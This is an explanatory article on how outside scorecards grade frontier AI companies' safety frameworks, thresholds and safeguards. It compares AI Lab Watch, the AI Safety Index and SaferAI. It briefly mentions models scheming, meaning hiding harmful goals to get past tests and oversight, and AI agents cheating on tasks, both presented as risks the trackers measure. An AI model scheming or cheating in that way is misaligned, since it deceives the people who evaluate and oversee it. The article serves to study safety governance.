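# Scorecards for frontier AI labs' safety commitments: how they grade present safeguards and test promised ones

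## What the companies have promised and who grades them

A frontier AI safety scorecard, or tracker, is a published comparison of how well the companies building the most capable AI models guard against severe harm. Someone outside the companies grades them by stated criteria. The main concerns are that a user might get a model's help in making a biological weapon, that a thief might copy the model and run it elsewhere, and that the model might pursue goals its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment.

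Much of what the trackers grade comes from the companies' own documents. Most leading developers publish a policy, generally called a frontier safety framework, that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and the measures they will take when a model has them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

### Test, threshold, safeguard

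The core of a framework is the company's promise to test a model for a dangerous capability, compare the result with a threshold that the company wrote down beforehand, and strengthen its safeguards if the model has reached the threshold. A safeguard here means any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as a filter on its answers or tighter control over the servers that hold it.

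OpenAI's rule for biological and chemical weapons is typical. It has two thresholds, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. A model reaches "High" when it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI then may not release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches "Critical" when it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it could, once connected to laboratory equipment, make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. That is sensible, since a model can be stolen before it is released. But the rule depends heavily on how OpenAI itself applies the words "meaningful"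 and "sufficiently".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a study of twelve companies by the French nonprofit SaferAI. It recommends that each framework pair a measurable risk indicator, such as a score on a test of dangerous knowledge, with a control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold, and if it cannot, the company should pause. The company should derive both thresholds from an explicit statement of how much risk it will accept.

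The companies' frameworks vary a good deal, so a grader learns rather little from the fact that a company has one. All twelve that METR compared include some measures against misuse of a released model, and eleven include measures to protect the model from theft. Only nine set capability thresholds (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not), and eight give conditions for halting development. The frameworks also cover different dangers. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common, while Cohere's document deals with matters such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

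### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September that year. The policy described levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, summarises Anthropic's commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

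Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In a post on its rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them. It said it had published the original policy because a public rule would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and might push rivals to adopt something similar. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months.

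Governments then took up the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Britain and South Korea obtained voluntary commitments from sixteen companies, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported, among them firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later. The law firm Freshfields summarised what they had agreed to:

- to publish a safety framework that states at what point a risk becomes "intolerable" unless mitigated;
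- to explain how they will keep below that point;
- not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep the risk below it;
- to release details of the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

Companies were slower to publish frameworks than to sign the commitments. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. METR's list in December of that year also had twelve names, compared with twenty signatories. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recorded no published framework for three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

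These documents were voluntary at first, but regulators have since begun to rely on them. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as one. The California law lists the subjects a framework must cover, including thresholds, but lets each company describe its own approach to them. The wording matters as much to regulators as to trackers, because a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one.

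### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

Every framework relies on an argument that a given model is safe enough to use. Zach Stein-Perlman, who built two of the trackers described below, sorts these arguments into two kinds, those showing that the model lacks the dangerous capability and those showing that it is safe even if it has the capability. Stein-Perlman (2025) writes in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that AI companies relied on the first kind until the spring of 2025.

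That argument depends on the quality of the tests behind it. Testers can fail to draw out an ability that a determined user would find, in which case a model's low score means little. Companies have also drawn reassuring conclusions without explaining them. Stein-Perlman complained in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that OpenAI had given no justification for concluding that its models could not meaningfully help novices create biological threats.

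Between May and August 2025, Anthropic (Claude Opus 4), OpenAI (ChatGPT Agent), Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) and xAI (Grok 4) each announced that a model might have dangerous biological capabilities, meaning that it could substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. On one test of practical virology, frontier models were already outscoring almost all expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialities.

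The word "might" in those announcements reflects how hard the risk is to measure. Anthropic reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high either, because answering questions is not the same as doing the laboratory work. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards without waiting for an answer, so the case for safety rests on whether those safeguards work.

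Safeguards against misuse have to work in two places because there are two ways to get at a model. Most people use a model through the company's servers, either in a chat product or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The company sees everything that passes through its servers, so it can add a classifier, a second model that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It can also close the accounts of people who keep making dangerous requests. These measures are called API safeguards.

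The other way is to hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines, without sending requests through the company's classifier, and can easily disable any safeguards that came with it. An attacker needs only one of the two ways to be open, and securing the weights doesn't stop a user who has learned to trick the classifier. A developer that argues from containment therefore has to argue that both are closed, and a tracker has to check both. If a developer publishes its weights, its API safeguards don't apply to the published copies, so it has to argue mainly that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

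Stein-Perlman points out that security strong enough to stop extremists from stealing a model's weights may not stop them from getting the weights another way. A more skilled thief could steal the weights first and then sell them, publish them or store them carelessly. Stein-Perlman adds that the companies avoid discussing this.

When the danger comes from the model itself rather than a human user, a developer may also argue that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Stelling and colleagues call this an alignment argument and distinguish it from a control argument, which holds that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model is capable of causing it. Either can be part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk.

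### Safeguards in force and safeguards promised

A framework usually mixes measures a company already has with measures it plans to adopt later, and the two require different kinds of checking.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections have been in force since May 2025, and the company commits to maintaining or improving them in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). They include classifiers aimed at chemical and biological weapons, special access for trusted users whose work the classifiers would otherwise block, and security controls. An outsider with an account can try to get a forbidden answer today and publish the result.

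In the same policy, Anthropic also promises to develop its internal red-teaming, in which staff attack the company's own safeguards to find weaknesses, until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a safeguard, and a bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting one.) Since Anthropic has yet to reach this target, a grader cannot test the result, but can ask whether the target is clear enough to check, whether it has a date, whether work has begun and how the company has treated earlier promises.

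A promised safeguard can become a present one. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described its ASL-3 plans in its policy change log, in what it called non-binding terms. The plans were for access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. ASL-3 was in use seven months later, so a grade for a safeguard needs a date.

Not every measure in a framework is a promise, either. Since February 2026 Anthropic has listed its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in neighbouring columns of one table. For models that could automate AI research, the industry column recommends security strong enough to stop theft even by well-resourced attackers, while the company column lists research projects on how such security might be achieved. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations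 unilaterally, but a hurried reader could easily mistake them for its own plans. Anthropic now uses the ASL label only for protections it already has, and its policy no longer promises ASL-4, a level it announced in 2023 and never fully defined.

Trackers could avoid much of this trouble by grading only what exists, but that would leave out most of the subject if Stein-Perlman is right that almost all the risk lies with more powerful future models. In Stein-Perlman's view, present practice is worth studying chiefly because it can reveal how honest and transparent a company is and whether it is on track. Trackers that take promises at face value, however, reward whichever company writes the most ambitious document.

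### The trackers

Four trackers come up repeatedly in this field. They grade different things, which is one reason why their results do not line up neatly.

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024 as an unfunded, unaffiliated one-person project. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes the site's method as collecting actions that would make frontier AI safer, then evaluating companies against them. Stein-Perlman later rebuilt the site from scratch. When presenting the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and to seeing the site mostly as a collection of information. A companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, first covered companies' tests for dangerous capabilities and later added the safeguards that companies now rely on.

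The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff gather evidence on each company, partly through a questionnaire, and a panel of seven outside experts assigns the grades. The July 2026 edition of its scorecard covers nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June. SaferAI rates only the companies' published frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company actually does.

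| Tracker | Author | What it grades | Scale | Latest edition and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | Companies' actions to avert extreme risks | Numerical scores | 15 September 2025; not maintained since |
| AI Safety Claims Analysis | Stein-Perlman | Companies' capability tests, safeguards and the safety claims based on them | Written analysis with a small scorecard | 1 September 2025; not maintained since |
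| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Safety practices across six areas, from risk assessment to governance | Letter grades, A+ to F | Fourth edition, July 2026; appears twice a year |
| SaferAI's ratings | SaferAI | Published frontier safety frameworks | 0% to 100% | July 2026; maintained |

The dates for AI Lab Watch, AI Safety Claims Analysis and SaferAI's ratings come from the Future of Life Institute's review of related work. Both of Stein-Perlman's sites predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so their pages on Anthropic's plans describe a document that no longer applies. Their analysis of what a good plan would contain is much less out of date.

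The trackers also borrow from one another. The Future of Life Institute's section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's list of indicators and evidence that SaferAI supplied, and its section on existential safety builds on AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research. The Institute's panel does all its own scoring. Still, when the Index and SaferAI both mark down the same framework, they have judged it by much the same criteria, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be.

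## Choosing what to score and turning it into a grade

Scorecard makers have to decide what to grade, which criteria and evidence to use, how to weight the criteria and how to combine the results. The Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and Stein-Perlman made these choices quite differently, which explains most of the disagreement between their rankings.

### What to grade

A tracker can grade a company's conduct, its documents or its preparations for models that do not exist yet. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers all three but focuses on conduct. For risk assessment, the institute asks reviewers to judge the tests a company has run on its current flagship models, not its stated commitments. One of the index's six domains covers published frameworks, and another covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems. SaferAI grades only documents. Stein-Perlman's AI Lab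 Watch graded conduct and preparation. A company earned points for testing its models and publishing safety research, and also for preparing to protect its model weights from the most capable attackers.

Some newer trackers grade models instead of companies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 model releases, with results on how well safeguards withstand attacks and how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. These results can help someone choose a product, but they do not show whether a company would delay a dangerous release or who inside it could order the delay. Conversely, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the AI Safety Index's company scores do not certify how safely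 any individual model performs in production.

Changing what is scored can reverse a ranking. In its first ratings, from October 2024, SaferAI assessed everything the companies had made public, including research papers and system cards, the reports companies issue with new models. It later assessed only their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a framework is a formal commitment, whereas a research paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped, and that the narrower scope is fairer to companies that publish less. Google DeepMind's score was twice Meta's in the 2024 round, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), but lower than Meta's in July 2025. The companies had also revised their documents between the rounds, so the change of method may not explain the whole reversal. Still, the two rounds are poor evidence that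 DeepMind had become less safe.

The idea of grading frameworks by a common rubric predates these ratings. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, grouped into three categories, with 21 indicators to make the criteria more concrete. The three researchers hoped public grades would encourage companies to compete on the quality of their frameworks. They also thought regulators should start learning to judge frameworks, because they might one day have to. They did not apply the rubric to any company. Stelling and colleagues thought criteria such as "robustness" were too general, because a grader still has to work out which practices would satisfy them, so they wrote 65 narrower ones.

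The choice of companies matters too. For the July 2026 Index, the Institute began with Arena, a public leaderboard of model quality, as it stood on 11 April. It then considered how much each company was still investing in new models, and made sure to include at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no model near the top of the leaderboard at the time. SaferAI scored only companies that had published a framework. This left out six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral, that had promised a framework but not produced one. Mistral has an F in the Index but no score in SaferAI's study, so a reader who sees only the study could easily overlook the broken promise.

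### Criteria

The Index's 37 indicators are headings under which the Institute collects evidence. The six on risk assessment include whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard its testers try to draw those capabilities out, and whether outside experts check the results. The nine on current harms include scores on public safety benchmarks and, new in July 2026, the company's record on serious incidents and its military work. Reviewers receive the evidence with a grading scale, and each decides how much weight to give each heading.

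SaferAI leaves its scorers less room. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and each has a checklist. One of them concerns risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. To do well, a framework has to define a tolerance for each kind of danger, at least in qualitative terms. The company could give an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks and a number of deaths for biological weapons, and a described scenario would also do. The scorer then chooses one of seven values:

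- 0% if the framework does not mention the matter;
- 10% for a bare acknowledgement;
- 25% for partial treatment with sparse detail;
- 50% for a structured approach with important gaps;
- 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps;
- 90% for comprehensive treatment;
- 100% for the highest possible standard.

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists SaferAI's mid-2025 scores on this criterion. Google DeepMind got 10%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 50%, and Meta and xAI 90%. Throughout, SaferAI gives less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

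This kind of checklist is good for detecting missing commitments but much worse for judging those that exist. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for having capability thresholds while setting them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could also score well for promising an outside audit, then hire an auditor without the expertise or independence to do it properly. Reviewers on the Index's panel can mark down a bad threshold, but they may well disagree about which thresholds are bad.

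Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in this way. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | **34%** |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | **33%** |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | **24%** |
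| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | **21%** |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | **20%** |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | **18%** |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | **18%** |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | **16%** |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | **16%** |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | **11%** |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | **10%** |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | **8%** |
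| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | **18%** |
| Best existing practices combined | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | **51%** |

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies had published for each criterion, using the usual weights. It would earn 51%, almost three times the median, which suggests that the low marks are not simply the result of an unrealistic standard. In governance it would earn 75%, probably because other industries have long known how to run a risk committee or an audit. It would earn only 28% in risk analysis, because nobody has yet written a good example to copy.

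The percentages depend heavily on the standard used. In an earlier exercise, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies' published safety policies against a government list of best practices, and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. SaferAI gave them 34% and 18%. The two exercises used different documents as well as different standards, so the lower scores don't show a decline. Anthropic scored well above Amazon in both, and that comparison is more reliable than either percentage. SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding standard because it thinks regulators and investors may expect the kind of assurance they get from other dangerous industries.

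### Evidence

A tracker of documents has a great advantage here because its evidence is complete. SaferAI's researchers had a little over 100 pages of frameworks to read. One researcher gave the initial scores for three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency between companies. The researchers published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so anyone who doubts a score can compare it with the passage behind it.

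Evidence about conduct has no such natural limit. For the July 2026 Index, the Institute's staff searched system cards, research papers, policy documents, interviews and news reports, and added results from outside safety benchmarks. On 20 April they also sent the companies a 35-question survey, mostly on matters that companies seldom discuss in public, such as whistleblower protection and their financial ties to outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had always responded before.

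Every tracker also needs a cut-off date, and a grade can become outdated within days. The Institute's reviewers finished scoring the July 2025 edition too early to consider xAI's release of Grok 4 that month. SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic applies to the May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

### Weights

SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally and nests the criteria inside them, so a criterion's share of the overall score is the product of several weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) shows how this works for a criterion on how precisely a company defines its method of risk modelling (tracing how a danger could cause harm). The criterion makes up 70% of its group, the group 40% of risk modelling, risk modelling 40% of risk identification, and risk identification 25% of the total. The criterion therefore counts for 2.8% of the overall score,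 nearly twice the average.

The Index sets no fixed weights for indicators within a domain, but it counts its six domains equally even though they contain different numbers of indicators. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four on existential safety would make up about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing about 1.7%. Weighting the domains equally is therefore also a substantial judgement, though a less noticeable one than assigning explicit percentages.

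Stein-Perlman gave each of AI Lab Watch's seven categories an explicit weight, based on how much the category mattered for safety and how much the criteria could reveal about it. The table below applies these weights to the site's scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind as of 13 July 2025, taken from a copy reposted on a blog. A company's points in a category are its score multiplied by the weight. Scheming here means that a model hides harmful goals to get past tests and oversight.

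| Category | Weight | Anthropic: score | Anthropic: points | DeepMind: score | DeepMind: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.88 | 29% | 7.83 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 0.63 | 8% | 1.68 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.52 | 56% | 7.84 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 1.44 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.36 | 5% | 0.60 |
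| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 2.80 | 13% | 1.04 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.84 | 26% | 1.56 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **27.47** | | **21.03** |

The totals match the 27% and 21% that AI Lab Watch published. The same calculation gives the published figures for OpenAI (17%), Meta (5%), xAI (3%) and Microsoft (3%), and comes within rounding of DeepSeek's 1%. The copied table is therefore at least internally consistent.

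Most of Anthropic's lead comes from testing its models, publishing research and sharing information. Someone who cares mainly about readiness for more dangerous models might prefer to count only scheming prevention, misuse prevention, extreme security and planning, which together have 51% of the weight. Anthropic earns 3.27 points in these four categories and DeepMind earns 4.32. Dividing by 0.51 gives averages of 6.4% and 8.5%, which puts DeepMind ahead. Rounding in the category scores cannot explain the change, since it could move each average by at most half a percentage point.

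DeepMind's two-point lead on this count is very weak evidence that it is better prepared, since both companies score below 10% and Stein-Perlman calls the scores largely judgement calls. It would also take a large change in the weights to alter the overall ranking. If the relative weights within each group stayed the same, the four categories would need about 88% of the total weight, instead of 51%, for DeepMind to draw level. Publishing the weights and category scores lets readers run this kind of test themselves.

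### From scores to a letter

The Institute's panel of reviewers for July 2026 included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, and each member graded only the domains close to their expertise. Reviewers give each company one letter grade per domain. The Institute converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' numbers to get a domain score and then averages the six domain scores.

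| Company | Risk assessment (6 indicators) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance and accountability (4) | Information sharing (10) | Overall score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | **2.66** | **C+** |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | **2.28** | **C** |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | **2.01** | **C** |
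| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | **1.32** | **D+** |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | **0.88** | **D-** |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | **0.87** | **D-** |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | **0.65** | **F** |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | **0.47** | **F** |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | **0.33** | **F** |

Averaging the letters in a row of this table gives too low a figure, probably because the Institute rounds each score down to the nearest letter. OpenAI's six letters, for example, average 2.10, while its published score is 2.28. All 24 overall grades in the three editions since July 2025 fit that rounding rule. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 is still a C+.

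Rounding down also explains why OpenAI appeared to lose a grade. Its score fell from 2.31 in December 2025, just enough for a C+, to 2.28 in July 2026, just short of one. The Institute's table shows a fall to C, although the text of the same report still gives OpenAI a C+. If the Institute rounded to the nearest grade, OpenAI would have kept its C+ and Anthropic would have had a B-.

A single reviewer could easily cause a difference of 0.03. If three people grade a domain and one marks OpenAI a step lower, say from B to B-, the domain average falls by 0.1 and the overall score by about 0.017, which alone would take 2.31 below the line. Between the two editions, the panel also shrank from eight experts to seven, and the Institute added the indicators on incidents and military work.

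OpenAI's total barely changed, but some of its domain grades moved more. It dropped from B to C+ in risk assessment, from C+ to C in governance and from B to B- in information sharing, while it rose from C- to C in current harms and from D to D+ in existential safety. The two-step fall in risk assessment probably deserves more attention than the overall grade, but Anthropic also fell from B to C+ in that domain, so stricter marking may be part of the reason. A tracker could help its readers by printing the number beside the letter, which the Institute does, and the range of the reviewers' grades, which the Institute keeps confidential.

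### Why Meta beat Google DeepMind in one ranking

The three trackers published scores for the same companies in July 2025 and disagreed sharply about two of them.

| Tracker | What it graded | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | Conduct and preparation | 21% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, overall | Mainly conduct | 1.76 (C-) | 1.06 (D) |
| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks only | Documents | D+ | D+ |
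| SaferAI | Documents | 20% | 22% |

AI Lab Watch, which counts what companies do, puts DeepMind about 16 points ahead of Meta. More than 11 of those points come from assessing risks and supporting safety research. SaferAI counts each of these only if the company's framework commits to it. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that Google had done some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. Stelling and colleagues give a similar account of the later study, in which Meta leads DeepMind by one point. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, whereas DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

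SaferAI's mid-2025 scores show how few passages can decide such a contest. Meta had 33% for risk identification against DeepMind's 17%, and 36% against 31% for risk analysis. The two were almost level on governance, at 15% and 16% in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025). In risk analysis the widest gap, 80 points, occurred twice: on the risk-tolerance criterion described above, and on whether the company would halt development if it could not make its safeguards strong enough. Meta scored 90% on halting and DeepMind 10%. That criterion supplies 3.25% of the total, so the gap on it was worth 2.6 points overall, more than Meta's entire lead. (Reviewers for the 2026 Index thought that both companies had since weakened their promises to pause.)

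The Index gives some support to this explanation. When its reviewers graded frameworks alone in July 2025, DeepMind's advantage disappeared and both companies got a D+. This suggests that the trackers disagreed much more about what to grade than about the facts, although it isn't independent confirmation because the reviewers used SaferAI's indicators.

DeepMind complained to TIME that the reports did not take into account all of its safety efforts. That is certainly true of SaferAI's ratings, which deliberately leave some out. SaferAI's result is more useful for learning what a company has bound itself to do, and the other two for learning how much safety work it was doing at the time. An average of all three would not be a good measure of either.

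### Objections to the grades

A company can raise its grade by publishing more without changing anything else it does. In the Index, one of the ten indicators on information sharing is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. The Institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. This is a serious objection to treating the grades as measurements of safety, but it affects the order of the leading companies less. Without the information-sharing domain, the remaining letter grades average about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta, which leaves their order unchanged. Omitting that domain does not remove the whole effect of disclosure, because the reviewers relied mostly on public evidence in the other domains too.

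Stelling and colleagues also defend rewarding disclosure in principle. They chose practices they believe companies should document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. They accept that detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but reply that frameworks are meant to create this kind of accountability. That is a good answer for a scorecard that grades documents, but it does not help someone who wants to know which company is safer.

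Other critics object to the numbers themselves. When Stein-Perlman presented the rebuilt AI Lab Watch in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, asked why the site had so many scores if its author did not feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information. A contributor to the site's design added that the scores helped readers find where companies differed most. Another reader, Anders Lindström, called it silly to give percentages based on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. Nobody in the discussion answered him. SaferAI can answer that question better for a single criterion because it has defined each value, but an overall 34% is still an average of many unlike things.

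AI Lab Watch also depended on one person's weights. A panel reduces that problem because each member's view counts for less, but it makes the result harder to check. Outsiders can recalculate Stein-Perlman's totals with their own weights, as above, but they can't do this within a domain of the Index, where each reviewer applies private weights and the individual grades are confidential. Anthropic leads five of the six domains and would stay first unless someone gave risk assessment almost all the weight. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 apart, so almost any change could reverse their order.

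The criteria may also suit some companies better than others. One indicator in the Index asks whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which is much harder once anyone can download the model. This puts developers that publish their weights at a disadvantage on that indicator, though they can still publish a framework or answer the survey. The Institute acknowledged a similar problem with Chinese companies in its July 2025 edition, noting that self-governance and information-sharing are less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture and that China already regulates advanced AI. It now gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain, which should help them interpret a company's silence but doesn't replace the missing evidence.

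Security is perhaps the largest gap in the scorecards. The Institute says that it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it, so it looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. But a company might test very carefully whether its model can hack other people's systems and still leave its own servers poorly defended. SaferAI can check whether a framework promises a level of security, but not whether the company has reached it. Stein-Perlman did give extreme security 12% of the weight, and no company scored above 5% on it. Secrecy could explain some of those low scores, and a scorecard that gives a zero for lack of evidence should make clear that the zero doesn't mean security is bad. Where the evidence is missing for every company, it may be better to leave the cell blank and keep it out of the average.

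Most of the evidence also comes from the companies being graded. The Institute assumes that official reports are truthful and calls this a significant limitation. SaferAI has the same difficulty with frameworks. For example, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish them. Only outside evidence can correct such an error, because averaging over more criteria or reviewers still relies on the same company statement. The Index already includes benchmark results, news reports and the record of serious incidents, and a tracker can obtain more evidence wherever anyone with an account can test a safeguard.

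## Grading the misuse safeguards on today's API access

API safeguards are easier to check than most of what trackers grade, because any user can test them, but a blocked request shows only that one filter fired once. A grader also needs to know what the company believes the model can do, how the filter fares against people who work hard to beat it, and whether some users never meet it at all. Six questions cover most of this:

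1. Does the company say that the model may have the dangerous capability?
2. If it denies this, do its test results support the denial?
3. Has it described its safeguards?
4. What evidence shows that they hold?
5. Do they cover all users and products?
6. Has an outsider tested them and published the results?

A company has little need for a classifier if its model cannot help someone make a weapon, so the second question can decide the grade when the company supports that claim well. If the company makes the claim without support, it should still have to answer the other four questions.

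### Whether the model is dangerous

A grader should first check how the company words its threshold, since a change in wording can change the result. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known weapons. CB-2, which concerns new weapons, used to cover a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts.

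The change affects how to read Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It calls the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thinks Mythos 5 could materially raise an expert team's chances of developing a new weapon. Under the old wording, Mythos 5 might well have reached CB-2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new threshold considers only one route to a weapon, but acknowledges that Anthropic put severe restrictions on biology anyway. A tracker should print the threshold wording in force next to the company's answer.

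The best guide to the second question is still Stein-Perlman's June 2025 comparison of evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Stein-Perlman concluded that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims of safety. The companies published scores, often high ones, and then declared a model safe without explaining how the scores led to that conclusion.

OpenAI's report on o3 shows the problem. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, a capability that would put them over its High threshold. It gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one test that OpenAI described it as reaching saturation, and on the other three it matched or clearly beat the human experts. From these results alone, a reader would probably guess that o3 was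 over the threshold. OpenAI may have had a good reason to place it below, since solving a laboratory problem on paper is much easier than growing a virus. But OpenAI gave no reason and did not say what score would have changed its mind, so the report fails the second question even if its conclusion was correct.

Low scores can mislead too. Meta once reported weak results on some cyberattack tests, but when other researchers repeated them more carefully, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that the model wasn't dangerous turned out to be right, but the low scores were poor evidence for it. Companies now commonly test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse requests. This removes one cause of misleadingly low scores.

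Some denials have improved since then, in that an outsider can at least check the argument behind them. For example, OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High in biology but denies that it is Critical. According to the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, the model scored below limits OpenAI had set in advance on tests of autonomous laboratory and design work.

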